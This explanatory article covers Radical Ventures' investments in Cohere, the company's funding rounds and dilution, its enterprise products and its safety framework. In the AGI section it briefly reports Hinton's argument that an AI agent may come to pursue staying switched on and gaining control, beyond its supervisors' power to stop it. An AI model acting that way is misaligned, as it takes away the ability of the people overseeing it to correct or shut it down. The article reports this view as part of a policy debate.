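# Radical Ventures and Cohere: the first investment, the later rounds and what they meant for Canadian AI

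## How Radical Ventures became Cohere's first investor

Radical Ventures is a Toronto venture capital firm that invests mainly in artificial intelligence. Cohere, also from Toronto and two years younger, sells large language models (software that reads and writes text) and AI agents to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019, and Radical backed it from the start. Dina reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026) that Cohere set out in October 2026 to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The federal government is to provide up to C$1.6 billion of that, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

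### Radical and its money

A venture capital firm raises a fund, a pool of money for buying shares in young private companies. Most of that money typically comes from limited partners (LPs), institutions such as pension funds that let the firm choose the companies. The companies sell new shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. A lead investor sets each round's terms and usually writes one of the largest cheques, and other investors join on the same terms.

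New shares dilute earlier investors, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company. An investor can keep its percentage by buying enough of each new round (a pro rata investment), but this gets expensive. Jordan Jacobs, Radical's co-founder and managing partner, gave an example in *Radical’s Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment* (Hemmadi, 2023). If a fund owns 20% of a $10 billion company that raises another $1 billion, the fund has to invest $200 million to keep its 20%. Jacobs said that was too much for the US$550 million fund Radical was then raising.

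Jacobs, a former entertainment lawyer, and Tomi Poutanen set up Radical in June 2017 with a small seed fund, while also running an AI start-up called Layer 6. They sold Layer 6 to TD Bank in January 2018, and Jacobs became the bank's chief AI officer. He left in May 2019 to invest full-time.

By then he had a far larger fund to invest. PSP Investments' *Radical Ventures Launches USD $350 Million VC Fund focused on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the launch date as 7 May and lists the main limited partners as two public pension investors (the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and PSP Investments itself), TD Bank Group and Wittington Investments. According to the release, Fund I, the 2017 fund, made pre-seed and seed investments, while Fund II would invest mostly at Series A and could keep investing as its companies grew.

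### The founders

Gomez was a research intern at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, when he and seven co-authors wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. A transformer language model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and it can write by repeating that step. To make each prediction, it weighs how much each word bears on the others. *Cohere* (Gupta and Wong, 2023) explains that a transformer can do more of this work in parallel than earlier designs could, so engineers can train it on much larger collections of text.

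Gomez finished a computer science degree at the University of Toronto in 2018 and began a doctorate, which he put aside for Cohere. He has said he was the paper's youngest author.

Frosst graduated from the same university in 2016. He sat in the front row of Geoffrey Hinton's course there and asked "lots of annoying questions", as he told First Time Founders' *Is Cohere the Next AI Powerhouse?* (2026). Hinton's decades of work on neural networks underlie most of modern AI. The Peak calls Frosst Hinton's first hire at Google Brain's Toronto lab. Frosst did research at the lab for several years and met Gomez there, who showed him the transformer.

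Zhang, the third founder, came from engineering. He left the University of Toronto without a degree to build back-end systems at a friend's start-up, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *Ivan Zhang* lists work in genomics, ad tech and cloud computing. In 2017 he and Gomez started FOR.ai, an independent research group. Zhang, who liked the idea of publishing papers as a dropout, told the investment firm Madrona in *Cohere's Ivan Zhang on Foundation Models, RAG, and Feedback Loops* (2023) that the group's after-work experiments ran until three in the morning, on specialised chips that Google lent to researchers for free.

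### Jacobs's account

Jacobs is the main source on Radical's part in the founding, and he gave his fullest account in the July 2023 interview with Hemmadi.

It begins with the transformer paper. Jacobs read the preprint in 2017, when he and his partners were deciding whether to raise a lot more money for Layer 6 or to sell it and run a fund full-time. The paper, he said, tipped them towards selling. He expected the technology to need five years to get into use outside Google, and said that ChatGPT arrived five years later, less two weeks. (ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so that count runs from mid-December 2017, about when they would have been settling the sale. From the preprint it is nearly five and a half years.)

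Jacobs and his colleagues had the idea for a company in late 2018 or early 2019. They thought that large language models would change how computers generate, summarise and classify text. They also knew that OpenAI had tied itself to Microsoft and its cloud service, Azure. So they asked who would serve customers that used other clouds or their own machines, a group Jacobs put at "90 per cent plus of the world". He reasoned that a company built for those customers could become one of the largest anywhere, and that it could be in Canada.

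Then they met Gomez, Frosst and Zhang. According to Jacobs, Radical worked with the three for six months before Cohere was incorporated.

| Date | Radical | Cohere's founders |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Jacobs and Poutanen start Radical with a small seed fund | Gomez and colleagues release the transformer paper |
| January 2018 | Jacobs and Poutanen sell Layer 6 to TD Bank | |
| Late 2018 to early 2019 | Jacobs and colleagues form their thesis about language models | |
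| About March 2019 (six months back from September) | Radical begins working with the founders | Zhang proposes a company to Gomez at some point in 2019 |
| 7 May 2019 | Radical launches its US$350 million fund | |
| September 2019 | Radical writes its first cheque at or near the founding | Gomez, Frosst and Zhang start Cohere |
| May 2021 | | Cohere comes out of stealth |

The September date comes from *Cohere's Aidan Gomez on commercializing generative AI* (Hemmadi, 2023), but other sources differ. *Welcome, Cohere!* (Salesforce Ventures, 2023) puts the founders' start in "early 2019", which would push the six months back into 2018, before Jacobs and his colleagues had fully formed their thesis. September fits Jacobs's account much better, and it means the conversations probably began while he was still working at TD.

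### What "first investor" means

Strictly, the first investor is the person or firm that bought shares before anyone else. More loosely, it is the first institutional investor, meaning the first fund or company to buy shares, perhaps after friends or individual researchers had invested their own money. People also use the phrase, or "founding investor", for someone who helped before the company was formed.

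Radical claims to have been Cohere's first investor in the strict sense. Jacobs said so most plainly in U of T News' *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development*, where he said that Radical "invested the very first cheque into the company in 2019". The interview promoted a conference that Cohere was co-producing, so Cohere had a fair chance to object if he was wrong. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation*, also wrote that Radical provided the first cheque, without citing a source. That is some support for the claim, but Hemmadi had interviewed Jacobs two years earlier and may have heard it from him.

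Other statements are similar but slightly vaguer. When Cohere came out of stealth, Jacobs wrote in *Humanity's Greatest Invention* that Radical had "invested on day 1". In August 2025 he still said "since day one" in a release from PSP Investments. Both statements would be true even if someone else had invested on the same day.

Private Capital Journal (2021) provides evidence, independent of Jacobs's memory, that Radical was Cohere's first institutional investor. Its list of investors in Cohere's Series A that September called Radical a "returning investor" and used that label for no other investor. So Radical had bought shares before the round, and the two other venture firms in it, Index Ventures and Section 32, apparently had not. The list doesn't show whether an individual invested before Radical.

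If anyone invested in Cohere before Radical, it was most likely one of the researchers who backed the company early. The University of Toronto's *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk* (2021) names Hinton, Ian Goodfellow, Raquel Urtasun and Sanja Fidler, and Jacobs's launch post adds Fei-Fei Li and Pieter Abbeel. Jacobs wrote that they had "since" joined Radical as investors, which means they invested after Radical did. Neither account gives the dates of their investments.

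The claim that Radical helped Cohere's founders before incorporation has the most statements supporting it, but nearly all of them come from Radical. The strongest is an editor's note above Toews's *Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI*, posted on Radical's blog the week of Cohere's Series B in 2022. According to the note, Jacobs began talking to the three founders about turning transformers into a language platform and "encouraged them to found what became Cohere".

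### The cheque itself

Neither Jacobs nor the reporters who covered the founding say how much Radical invested, in which month or at what share price. Company registry records or securities filings might include these details.

Radical's first cheque to Cohere was probably a few million dollars at most. After its Series B, Cohere put its total funding at more than US$170 million. The Series A had raised US$40 million and the Series B US$125 million, which leaves a little over US$5 million for everything earlier. Turing Post, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports a first early-stage round of US$5 million in 2020 but does not name the investors. Radical's cheque may have been part of that round or separate from it.

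It is just as uncertain which fund paid. Under the 2019 division of labour, Fund I handled pre-seed and seed deals, so a company with no product or revenue belonged there. But Fund II is the more natural guess by date, because Radical had launched it four months before Cohere was founded. Jacobs's remarks to Hemmadi also suggest Fund II. He said that Radical's "first institutional fund" had bought large stakes in a few early winners and then used up its capacity to invest more, so the firm created a separate "opportunity fund" to keep investing. He didn't name the winners. If Cohere was among them and Fund II paid, Canadian pension money was in the company from its first weeks.

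U of T News described Jordan Jacobs as "a founding investor and board director of Cohere" in an undated article that seems to be from 2023. His biography on Radical Ventures' site lists directorships at a research institute and at Tennis Canada but not at Cohere, though the firm may leave portfolio companies out of its biographies. It is unclear whether he still holds the board seat, or whether it came with the first investment.

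### Whose idea was it?

"Cohere was a thesis we had", Jacobs told Hemmadi. The founders tell it differently, and in their versions Radical hardly comes up.

Zhang's account is the most detailed. He told Madrona that in 2019 he suggested to Gomez that they start something together. Their first idea was a service that would compress other people's neural networks so they ran more efficiently. It failed because almost nobody was using deep learning, so they had nobody to sell to. Meanwhile, Gomez had watched team after team at Google adopt the transformer, and they had seen from OpenAI's GPT-2 that such models could write and that larger ones worked better. They quit their jobs and brought Frosst along, although they had "no idea what the product was going to be".

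Gomez told Hemmadi he was frustrated that impressive demonstrations had been followed by stagnation, and that the three eventually decided they would have to build something themselves. He agrees with Zhang that they had no product at first. He told Gupta and Wong that in the beginning they just built the infrastructure for training large models on whatever computers they could get. Frosst's account in First Time Founders is the closest to a business plan. He and Gomez had noticed that the best model for a language task was now one trained on many tasks, rather than on that task alone. Few companies could afford to build such a model, so somebody would have to build it for the rest.

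None of the three denies that Jacobs encouraged them, and founders asked about their technology have little reason to mention their investors. Still, two of Gomez's accounts are on Radical's own website. In *Founder Story*, Gomez says he founded the company "along with two of my friends". In Radical Ventures' *Aidan Gomez on Building an AI Business*, Jacobs himself asks Gomez why he left Google, and Gomez attributes the decision to "months of discussing with my Co-Founders".

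The two stories can both be true. The two friends already wanted to start a company and had dropped one idea for it, and they could easily have spent the spring and summer of 2019 talking to an investor who was looking for people to build language models. Jacobs may well have hardened their resolve, and the money presumably made it easier to quit. But the first thing they built doesn't seem to reflect his thesis about cloud customers. It was a browser extension that completed people's sentences in any text box, and Zhang and Gomez planned to fund it with advertising. It proved too fiddly to build, and after a few months they dropped it and began offering the model directly to software developers.

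## Radical's part in Cohere's later funding rounds

To sell its models to software developers, Cohere had to keep training better ones. In *Cohere raises $40 million Series A financing*, Jacobs put the cost at millions of dollars per model, so a first cheque of a few million would not have paid for many. Cohere has raised money every year since 2021.

In the same post, Jacobs announced Radical's "continued commitment" to the company. An investor can continue to back a company in three ways. It can simply keep the shares it has. It can buy more in a later round. Or it can lead a round, which often brings a board seat as well. Index Ventures led Cohere's Series A, and its partner Mike Volpi joined the board, according to the research firm Sacra. Patrick Pichette of the Montreal firm Inovia Capital joined when Inovia co-led the 2025 round. (Pichette has since left the board to become the federal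 government's digital transformation chief, as McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, reported.)

Radical bought more shares in at least three rounds and co-led one of them.

### The rounds

The figures for Series A and B come from Sacra, and most of those for 2023 to August 2025 come from Hemmadi. A dash marks a figure or name missing from these accounts.

| Round | Date | New money | Valuation | Lead | Radical's documented role |
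|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | September 2021 | US$40 million | – | Index Ventures | Bought shares |
| Series B | February 2022 | US$125 million | – | Tiger Global | Bought shares |
| Series C | June 2023 | US$270 million | US$2.2 billion | Inovia Capital | Not named (partial list) |
| Series D | Mid-2024 | US$500 million | US$5.5 billion | – | Not named (partial list) |
| 2025 round | August 2025 | US$500 million | US$6.8 billion | Radical and Inovia | Co-led |
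| Extension of the 2025 round | September 2025 | US$100 million | About US$7 billion | – | Not named among the new buyers |
| Series E, first close | October 2026 | Up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) | C$35.7 billion (about US$25.5 billion) | Schwarz Group | Not named |

The evidence that Radical took part in the Series A is good, because Jacobs announced the purchase himself that week. The evidence for the Series B is Sacra's list of participants. Neither source states how much Radical invested.

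Radical's part in the next two rounds is unclear. Hemmadi's look back at Series C names only the lead investor, Inovia. The University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere* covers a first instalment of US$450 million in Series D. It names Nvidia and Salesforce among the returning investors, and Cisco and the pension investor PSP Investments among the new ones. Neither source lists every investor, so Radical could have bought shares in either round.

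Radical may have bought no shares in Series C. In July 2023, a month after that round, Jacobs told Hemmadi that Radical wanted to write follow-on cheques "for the next round or two after we first invest", and only for some companies. If Radical bought shares in Series A and B and then stopped, that would fit the policy. But Jacobs was describing the fund he was then raising, and an earlier fund had made the first investment in Cohere.

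Reports also differ on the Series D valuation. Hemmadi gives US$5.5 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia backs $500M funding round for Cohere at $6.8B valuation* (2025) gives US$5 billion. These figures could both be right, since US$5 billion may be the pre-money valuation (the company's agreed value before the new investment) and US$5.5 billion the post-money valuation, which includes the US$500 million raised. SiliconANGLE also calls the August 2025 round "Series D", so anyone comparing reports could easily confuse the two rounds.

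### Co-leading in 2025

In August 2025 Radical moved from participating in Cohere's funding rounds to co-leading one. Torys' *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025) describes the round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than Cohere sought. AMD, Nvidia, Salesforce and PSP Investments invested again, and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan (HOOPP) invested for the first time.

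Radical paid from its first growth fund, which it had raised the year before with nearly US$800 million for later-stage companies. Inovia used a growth fund of US$350 million. A growth fund has its own limited partners, so Radical has at least two separate holdings in Cohere. The investors in its early fund own shares bought before Cohere had a product, and the investors in its growth fund own shares bought at the 2025 price.

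Radical's decision to lead the round may have reflected confidence in Cohere, which it had known for six years and presumably understood better than a newcomer could. Jacobs pointed to Cohere's fast-growing list of corporate and government customers. But Radical and Inovia already owned Cohere shares, so they had an interest that an outside lead would not have had, because a high price raised the value of those shares on paper.

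The new investors offer some reassurance on this point, because HOOPP had no earlier stake to protect. The government-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management, which committed another US$100 million that September, apparently had none either. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) attributes the whole extension to these two, so Radical probably did not add to its August investment.

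The extension also indicates that the US$6.8 billion valuation was almost certainly post-money. If it was, another US$100 million would bring the company to US$6.9 billion, which rounds to Bloomberg's figure of US$7 billion. If it was pre-money, the total would be US$7.4 billion. On that basis, the shares sold in August made up about 7.4% of the company.

### Why early investors struggle to keep up

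Suppose an investor owns a fraction *p* of a company with a pre-money valuation of *V*, and the company raises new money *R*. To keep its percentage, the investor must buy the same fraction of the new shares:

cost of keeping the stake = *p* × *R*

If it buys nothing, it owns a smaller part of a larger total:

stake after buying nothing = *p* × *V* / (*V* + *R*)

The first formula does not include the valuation. A higher valuation means less dilution for an investor who skips the round, but it does not reduce the amount an investor must put in to keep the same percentage stake. That amount grows with the size of the round, while the fund that made the first investment stays the same size.

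In Jacobs's example, the US$200 million cheque to a single company would have used 36% of the fund he was raising. If the US$10 billion in that example is a pre-money figure, the stake of a fund that bought no new shares would fall from 20% to 18.2%.

Jacobs had several remedies. Radical had already set up its opportunity fund, and it was making its next main fund larger so that it could keep its percentage for longer. A venture firm can also pass its right to buy new shares to its own limited partners. A large pension fund can afford a US$200 million cheque more easily than a venture fund can. The pension fund then owns the new shares directly, and the venture firm's own percentage falls.

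PSP Investments, a limited partner in Radical's 2019 fund, bought Cohere shares directly in 2024 and 2025. These purchases look like the last of Jacobs's remedies, but PSP may just as well have negotiated its own place in those rounds.

### What Series E would cost a 10% holder

Cohere (2026) announced the first close of its Series E on 29 October, meaning that an initial group of investors had committed and others could still join. The companies of Schwarz Group, a German retailer, lead the round.

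Dina cites Bloomberg's valuation of Cohere at US$20.5 billion before the new funding, which could add up to US$5 billion (C$7 billion). The resulting post-money valuation of US$25.5 billion matches Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion at an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar. The post-money valuation is based on Cohere raising the full amount. The company would not tell Bloomberg how much it had secured, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, said the first close included "most of it".

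The table is based on a hypothetical investor who owns 10% of Cohere before each round. The 10% is not an estimate of Radical's stake.

| | August 2025 | Series E, if Cohere raises it all |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | US$6.3 billion | US$20.5 billion |
| New money | US$0.5 billion | US$5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | US$6.8 billion | US$25.5 billion |
| Cost of keeping 10% | US$50 million | US$500 million |
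| Stake after buying nothing | 9.3% | 8.0% |

The cost of maintaining Radical's percentage stake in Cohere rose tenfold in fourteen months. US$500 million is more than 60% of the growth fund Radical used for its 2025 investment, and that fund had already invested some of its money in Cohere.

An investor who buys no shares in a round ends up with a smaller percentage of the company, but its stake is worth the same immediately afterwards. A 10% stake in Cohere was worth US$2.05 billion before Series E and became an 8.04% stake of equal value. The investor gives up some of its say in the company and part of any later growth.

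Dilution adds up over several rounds. An investor that held 10% of Cohere just before Series C and never bought again would have held about 7.3% after the 2025 extension, if the reported valuations for 2023 to 2025 are all post-money. Cohere's later merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha would reduce that stake to about 6.6% if Cohere's shareholders get about 90% of the combined company, an unconfirmed figure reported by the aggregator Komo. A full Series E would then reduce it to 5.3%, and new shares for employees would lower it further.

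Keeping the full 10% through the share sales would have cost about US$637 million, nearly four-fifths of it in Series E. That spending would not have undone the dilution from the merger, because the right to buy into new rounds usually excludes shares that a company issues to pay for an acquisition.

### Did Radical invest in Series E?

The reported investor lists do not name Radical. Dina names Schwarz Group as the lead investor, Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government as new investors, and Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures as earlier ones. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* lists the same investors. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026), published four days after the announcement, gives a shorter list.

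Radical's absence from the lists is weak evidence that it stayed out. PSP Investments, HOOPP, AMD, Salesforce and the Business Development Bank of Canada are also missing from them, though all five bought Cohere shares in 2025. Such lists can leave out earlier investors. Dina counts Prosperity7 as one, but neither Hemmadi nor Torys mentions it in the 2025 round, and it is not in the University of Toronto's list for Series D.

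Radical may have bought a small amount, passed its right to others or bought nothing. It could also join at a later close. Its absence from the lists does not suggest that it sold, since an investor can skip a round and keep all its shares. *Radical Ventures Secured Over $1 Billion at First Close* (2026) still included Cohere in Radical's portfolio in September 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

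The fund in that headline makes a later purchase more plausible. On 15 September, Radical Ventures (2026) announced the first close of its Breakouts Fund, which it called the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. The fund then had just over US$1 billion from backers including PSP Investments, HOOPP, the Canada Pension Plan's investment arm and several banks. Jacobs expects it to grow to several billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). The fund is meant for late-stage AI companies, a description that broadly fits Cohere.

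Still, US$500 million would be a lot for the Breakouts Fund to put into one company. The fund plans to back about 12 companies that might one day be worth a trillion dollars each. If it reached US$3 billion and split the money evenly, each company would get US$250 million. That is half of what the hypothetical 10% holder would need, and as much as a 5% holder would need.

Where Radical falls on that scale is unknown. None of these accounts of Cohere's rounds gives Radical's percentage, and the 20% in Jacobs's example was hypothetical. Radical's position cannot be worked out from the valuations without also knowing the size of its early holding and its later cheques.

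## What Cohere sells and what it means by responsible deployment

Cohere sells to organisations that hold sensitive data and want to use AI without handing that data over. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion* that Cohere wanted to dominate this market and saw no need for a consumer chatbot.

### The products

Cohere's Command models write text. Embed and Rerank search a company's documents for passages for Command to use. North, the flagship product, is a platform for AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. According to PSP Investments, North brings the other products together.

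*Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed* (Konrad, 2025) reports that Cohere spent 18 months building North before its August 2025 launch, and tested it with the bank RBC, Dell, Bell and Ensemble Health Partners. Gomez calls privacy the most underrated obstacle to companies' use of AI. He told Konrad that an assistant is "half blind" if it cannot access a firm's most valuable documents.

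### One question inside a bank

Suppose a mortgage adviser asks North whether the bank lends to self-employed people with only fourteen months of accounts. The bank runs Cohere's software in its own data centre, an arrangement called private deployment. A typical system would answer by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and writes its answer from them:

1. Before anyone asks anything, Embed converts each passage of the bank's lending rules into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The bank keeps the vectors in an index.
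2. Embed converts the adviser's question into a vector *q*. The search software compares it with the vector *d* of each passage: similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). A score near 1 means a close match. The search can therefore find a rule about "sole traders with a short trading history", although it shares hardly a word with the question.
3. Rerank reads the question alongside each of the best hundred or so passages and scores how well the passage answers it. This is slower than comparing vectors, so Rerank works only on the shortlist.
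4. Command receives the question and the top few passages, and writes an answer that cites them.
5. North shows the adviser the answer. It could also draft a letter to the customer, if the bank has given it that job.

The question, the lending rules, the vectors and the answer all stay on the bank's machines. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) says it has no access to customers' data or computing environments in fully private deployments. It packages its models in containers (self-contained bundles of software) and supplies updated ones when someone finds a security flaw.

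A bank can also run the software in a virtual private cloud, an isolated part of a cloud company's data centre. Cohere still cannot see the data, but the data is on the cloud company's hardware. If the bank lets North use an outside service such as web search, whatever the agent sends to that service leaves the bank.

The adviser may get a reply that is private and well cited but still wrong, for example if the index contains last year's lending rules.

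### Revenue and customers

The usual measure of Cohere's growth is annual recurring revenue (ARR), its current subscription and contract income projected over a year.

| Date | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About US$35 million in annualised revenue | Press reports |
| End of 2024 | US$62 million ARR | Sacra's estimate |
| By August 2025 | US$100 million ARR | Reuters, cited by Konrad |
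| 2025 | US$240 million ARR | Sacra's estimate |
| Year to September 2026 | ARR growth above 165% | Cohere |

Konrad, citing Reuters, wrote that ARR had doubled in the first half of 2025 to US$100 million, which implies about US$50 million at the start of the year, less than Sacra's estimate of US$62 million. The 2026 growth rate means that ARR was more than 2.65 times its level a year before, but Cohere gave no dollar figure for either date, so the rate doesn't give a reliable 2026 total.

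Dina reported that Cohere also said it had 300 customers, including Fujitsu, PwC and TD Bank, twenty times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025. Konrad had named ten companies that were using Cohere's models or testing North that August, so 15 seems low for the whole business. Perhaps Cohere counts only customers of North, or only contracts above a certain size.

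Sacra estimates that private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. If that is roughly right, Cohere cannot see how customers use most of what it sells.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A bank's security chief would call an AI system safe if nobody could steal data through it. A manager using it to screen job applicants would want accurate and fair output. Researchers who worry about catastrophe ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

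In its framework, Cohere defines "secure" as protecting systems and data from a breach, and "safe" as avoiding harmful output. It argues that business customers need both.

Cohere's **data security** has the best outside evidence. In May 2026 Cohere announced that it had achieved FedRAMP High authorization, the strictest tier of the US government's security programme for cloud services. It did so through Second Front, whose platform extends its own authorization to the software it hosts. The authorization is therefore evidence of security when the government uses Cohere's software through that platform, but it is little evidence of security in a bank's own installation. Cohere has also appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, and proposed buying AISLE to strengthen its security.

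The framework gives the most practical detail on reliable and harmless output. Cohere rates possible harms by their likelihood and severity in a business setting. It rates discrimination by a model that summarises job applicants' résumés high on both. It rates malware high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, because employers usually control what staff do with company tools.

Customers can choose a "strict" safety mode, which blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, or a "contextual" mode, which would let a history teacher ask about a massacre. Cohere also tries to limit over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request. It points out that a model would be discriminating if it refused to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

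Cohere's framework gives much less attention to protection against severe misuse or loss of control. When announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks." Other developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and promise extra safeguards if a model reaches them, but Cohere declines to do so. It argues that research on these dangers is immature. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need to take, and that they don't systematically compare a model's help with what an attacker could find on the internet.

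Those criticisms were fair for some of the research. But when studies of a danger are weak, better ones are needed, and the framework includes no plan to test whether Cohere's own models could give such help.

Cohere's launch rule has the same gap. The company considers a model ready when tests find "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and calls this its "bright line". A new model could pass if it gave the same proportion of biased answers as the old one but was far better at breaking into computer networks, unless Cohere happened to test for that skill. Gomez has delegated the final decision to Cohere's chief scientist.

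### What Cohere has promised

Cohere has signed up to at least five sets of principles or commitments since 2022.

| Date | Commitment | What it asks of Cohere | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Joint principles with OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Prohibit misuse and enforce the ban; document weaknesses; share lessons | Usage policy, model documentation, safety guides |
| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Test models before release; protect unreleased weights; invite reports of flaws | Cohere's accounts of its red teaming, access controls and bug bounty |
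| September 2023 | Canada's voluntary code for generative AI | Follow principles on accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness | Mostly Cohere's own descriptions of its practices |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Framework published February 2025, without thresholds for catastrophic risks |
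| 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Document models and respect copyright; manage systemic risk in the most capable models | Cohere's signature |

Cohere says it red-teams its models, which means attacking them to find their faults, and runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. It names the US standards agency NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence as possible outside participants in its red teaming. These are useful signs of effort, but nearly all of them come from Cohere itself.

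The Seoul commitments are the hardest to reconcile with Cohere's record. Signatories agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. Cohere presents its framework as part of those commitments and published it on 11 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Its launch rule compares a new model with an earlier one. On an ordinary reading, that does not define an intolerable risk, though Cohere could argue that the rule is a kind of threshold.

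OpenAI's 2022 *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* lists ways to enforce a ban on misuse: limits on how often customers can call a model, content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for odd activity. These all suit a model that the developer runs itself and customers reach over the internet, which was how the three companies sold their models at the time. The companies hoped its principles would also be useful for other kinds of release.

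Private deployment gives the customer control of most of those tools. Cohere monitors for abuse and cuts off offenders where it can see how people use its models. In other deployments, it works with customers to make sure they understand that monitoring is their job. In the bank example, Cohere cannot read the adviser's questions, which gives the bank privacy but also means Cohere would not notice if an employee used the model to write malware.

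That may be a reasonable trade for a bank, which has regulators and a security team, but it is harder to judge for military customers. Cohere (2025) called defence and intelligence services early adopters of its secure AI and suggested that AI could inform their operational planning, yet the framework's worked examples of harm cover only hiring, writing and computer code.

### AGI and existential risk

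Cohere's slogan is "ROI, not AGI". ROI is the customer's return on investment, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. In 2025, Frosst told *The New York Times* that current technology, which predicts the next word or pixel, was not enough to reach AGI. In a March 2026 interview with First Time Founders, he discussed what the programme called the industry's "AGI obsession".

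In Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), Gomez was asked whether AGI had already arrived and answered "in many respects, yes". He thought that models could basically exceed people at whatever problem developers pointed them towards. He worried that AI may displace more workers than earlier machines did, because a loom did one thing whereas AI looks "so much more like us". He wanted governments to prepare retraining schemes and perhaps job guarantees.

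He also said that Cohere was not trying to compete "at the very frontier", because that was a contest over who could spend the most. He said models were already good enough for about 90% of what businesses wanted, and many companies had not yet caught up with models from a year or two earlier.

Geoffrey Hinton, an early investor in Cohere, is the best-known critic of this relaxed view of catastrophe. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and in December 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. He argues that this could happen without anyone wanting it, because an agent that can set its own intermediate goals will tend to find that staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any task. If it is also much more intelligent than the people supervising it, they may be unable to stop it. Hinton can think of few cases of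 a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

Cohere replies in the framework that long-term risks deserve consideration but that its safety work should target what it can measure now. Before the first international AI safety summit in 2023, Gomez similarly argued that doomsday scenarios were distracting the public from nearer dangers such as misinformation.

Hinton and Cohere disagree partly about when to act. Hinton thinks waiting for measurable evidence of a loss of control could mean waiting too long. Cohere could answer that it trails the leading laboratories, so others will encounter the most dangerous capabilities first. That is a decent argument for a company a year or two behind, but it weakens as Cohere raises money for larger models. A rival's tests also may not cover Cohere's own system.

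By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted AI development to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Gomez objected in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. He wrote that "AI needs guardrails", but that a few dominant companies should not write them or decide how fast the technology moves, an arrangement he called a cartel.

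His main precedent was the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status without publishing how another firm could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and the issuers they rated paid them. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

The comparison is a good warning about who should evaluate AI models. It doesn't show whether the models are dangerous, and the rating firms failed by understating risk. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because rules designed by larger rivals could shut Cohere out. He repeated his point two days later in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026) reported that he also challenged predictions of doom at the ALL IN conference.

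His essay went further than the 2025 framework on one danger, cyberattacks. He warned that the cost of attacking computer systems was falling faster than the cost of defending them, and that the skill used to find flaws in a customer's code can also be used to find them in someone else's.

### Open weights

In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+, its most powerful model to date, with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training and use them to run or alter it. Frosst argued that AI would empower people only if they owned it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*. Cohere also pitched the model as an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, the popular open models from China.

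That July, Cohere signed an open letter in favour of open weights that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shared. BetaKit reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Cohere was the only signatory with headquarters in Canada. Frosst wrote that without open weights, AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Anthropic was the main holdout. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but had reservations about their effect on safeguards.

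Giving a model away doesn't have to ruin Cohere's business. Gomez told Newcomer Pod that open models look cheap until a company has to host them, build software around them and keep it up to date. He compared them to open-source databases, which most companies pay someone else to run.

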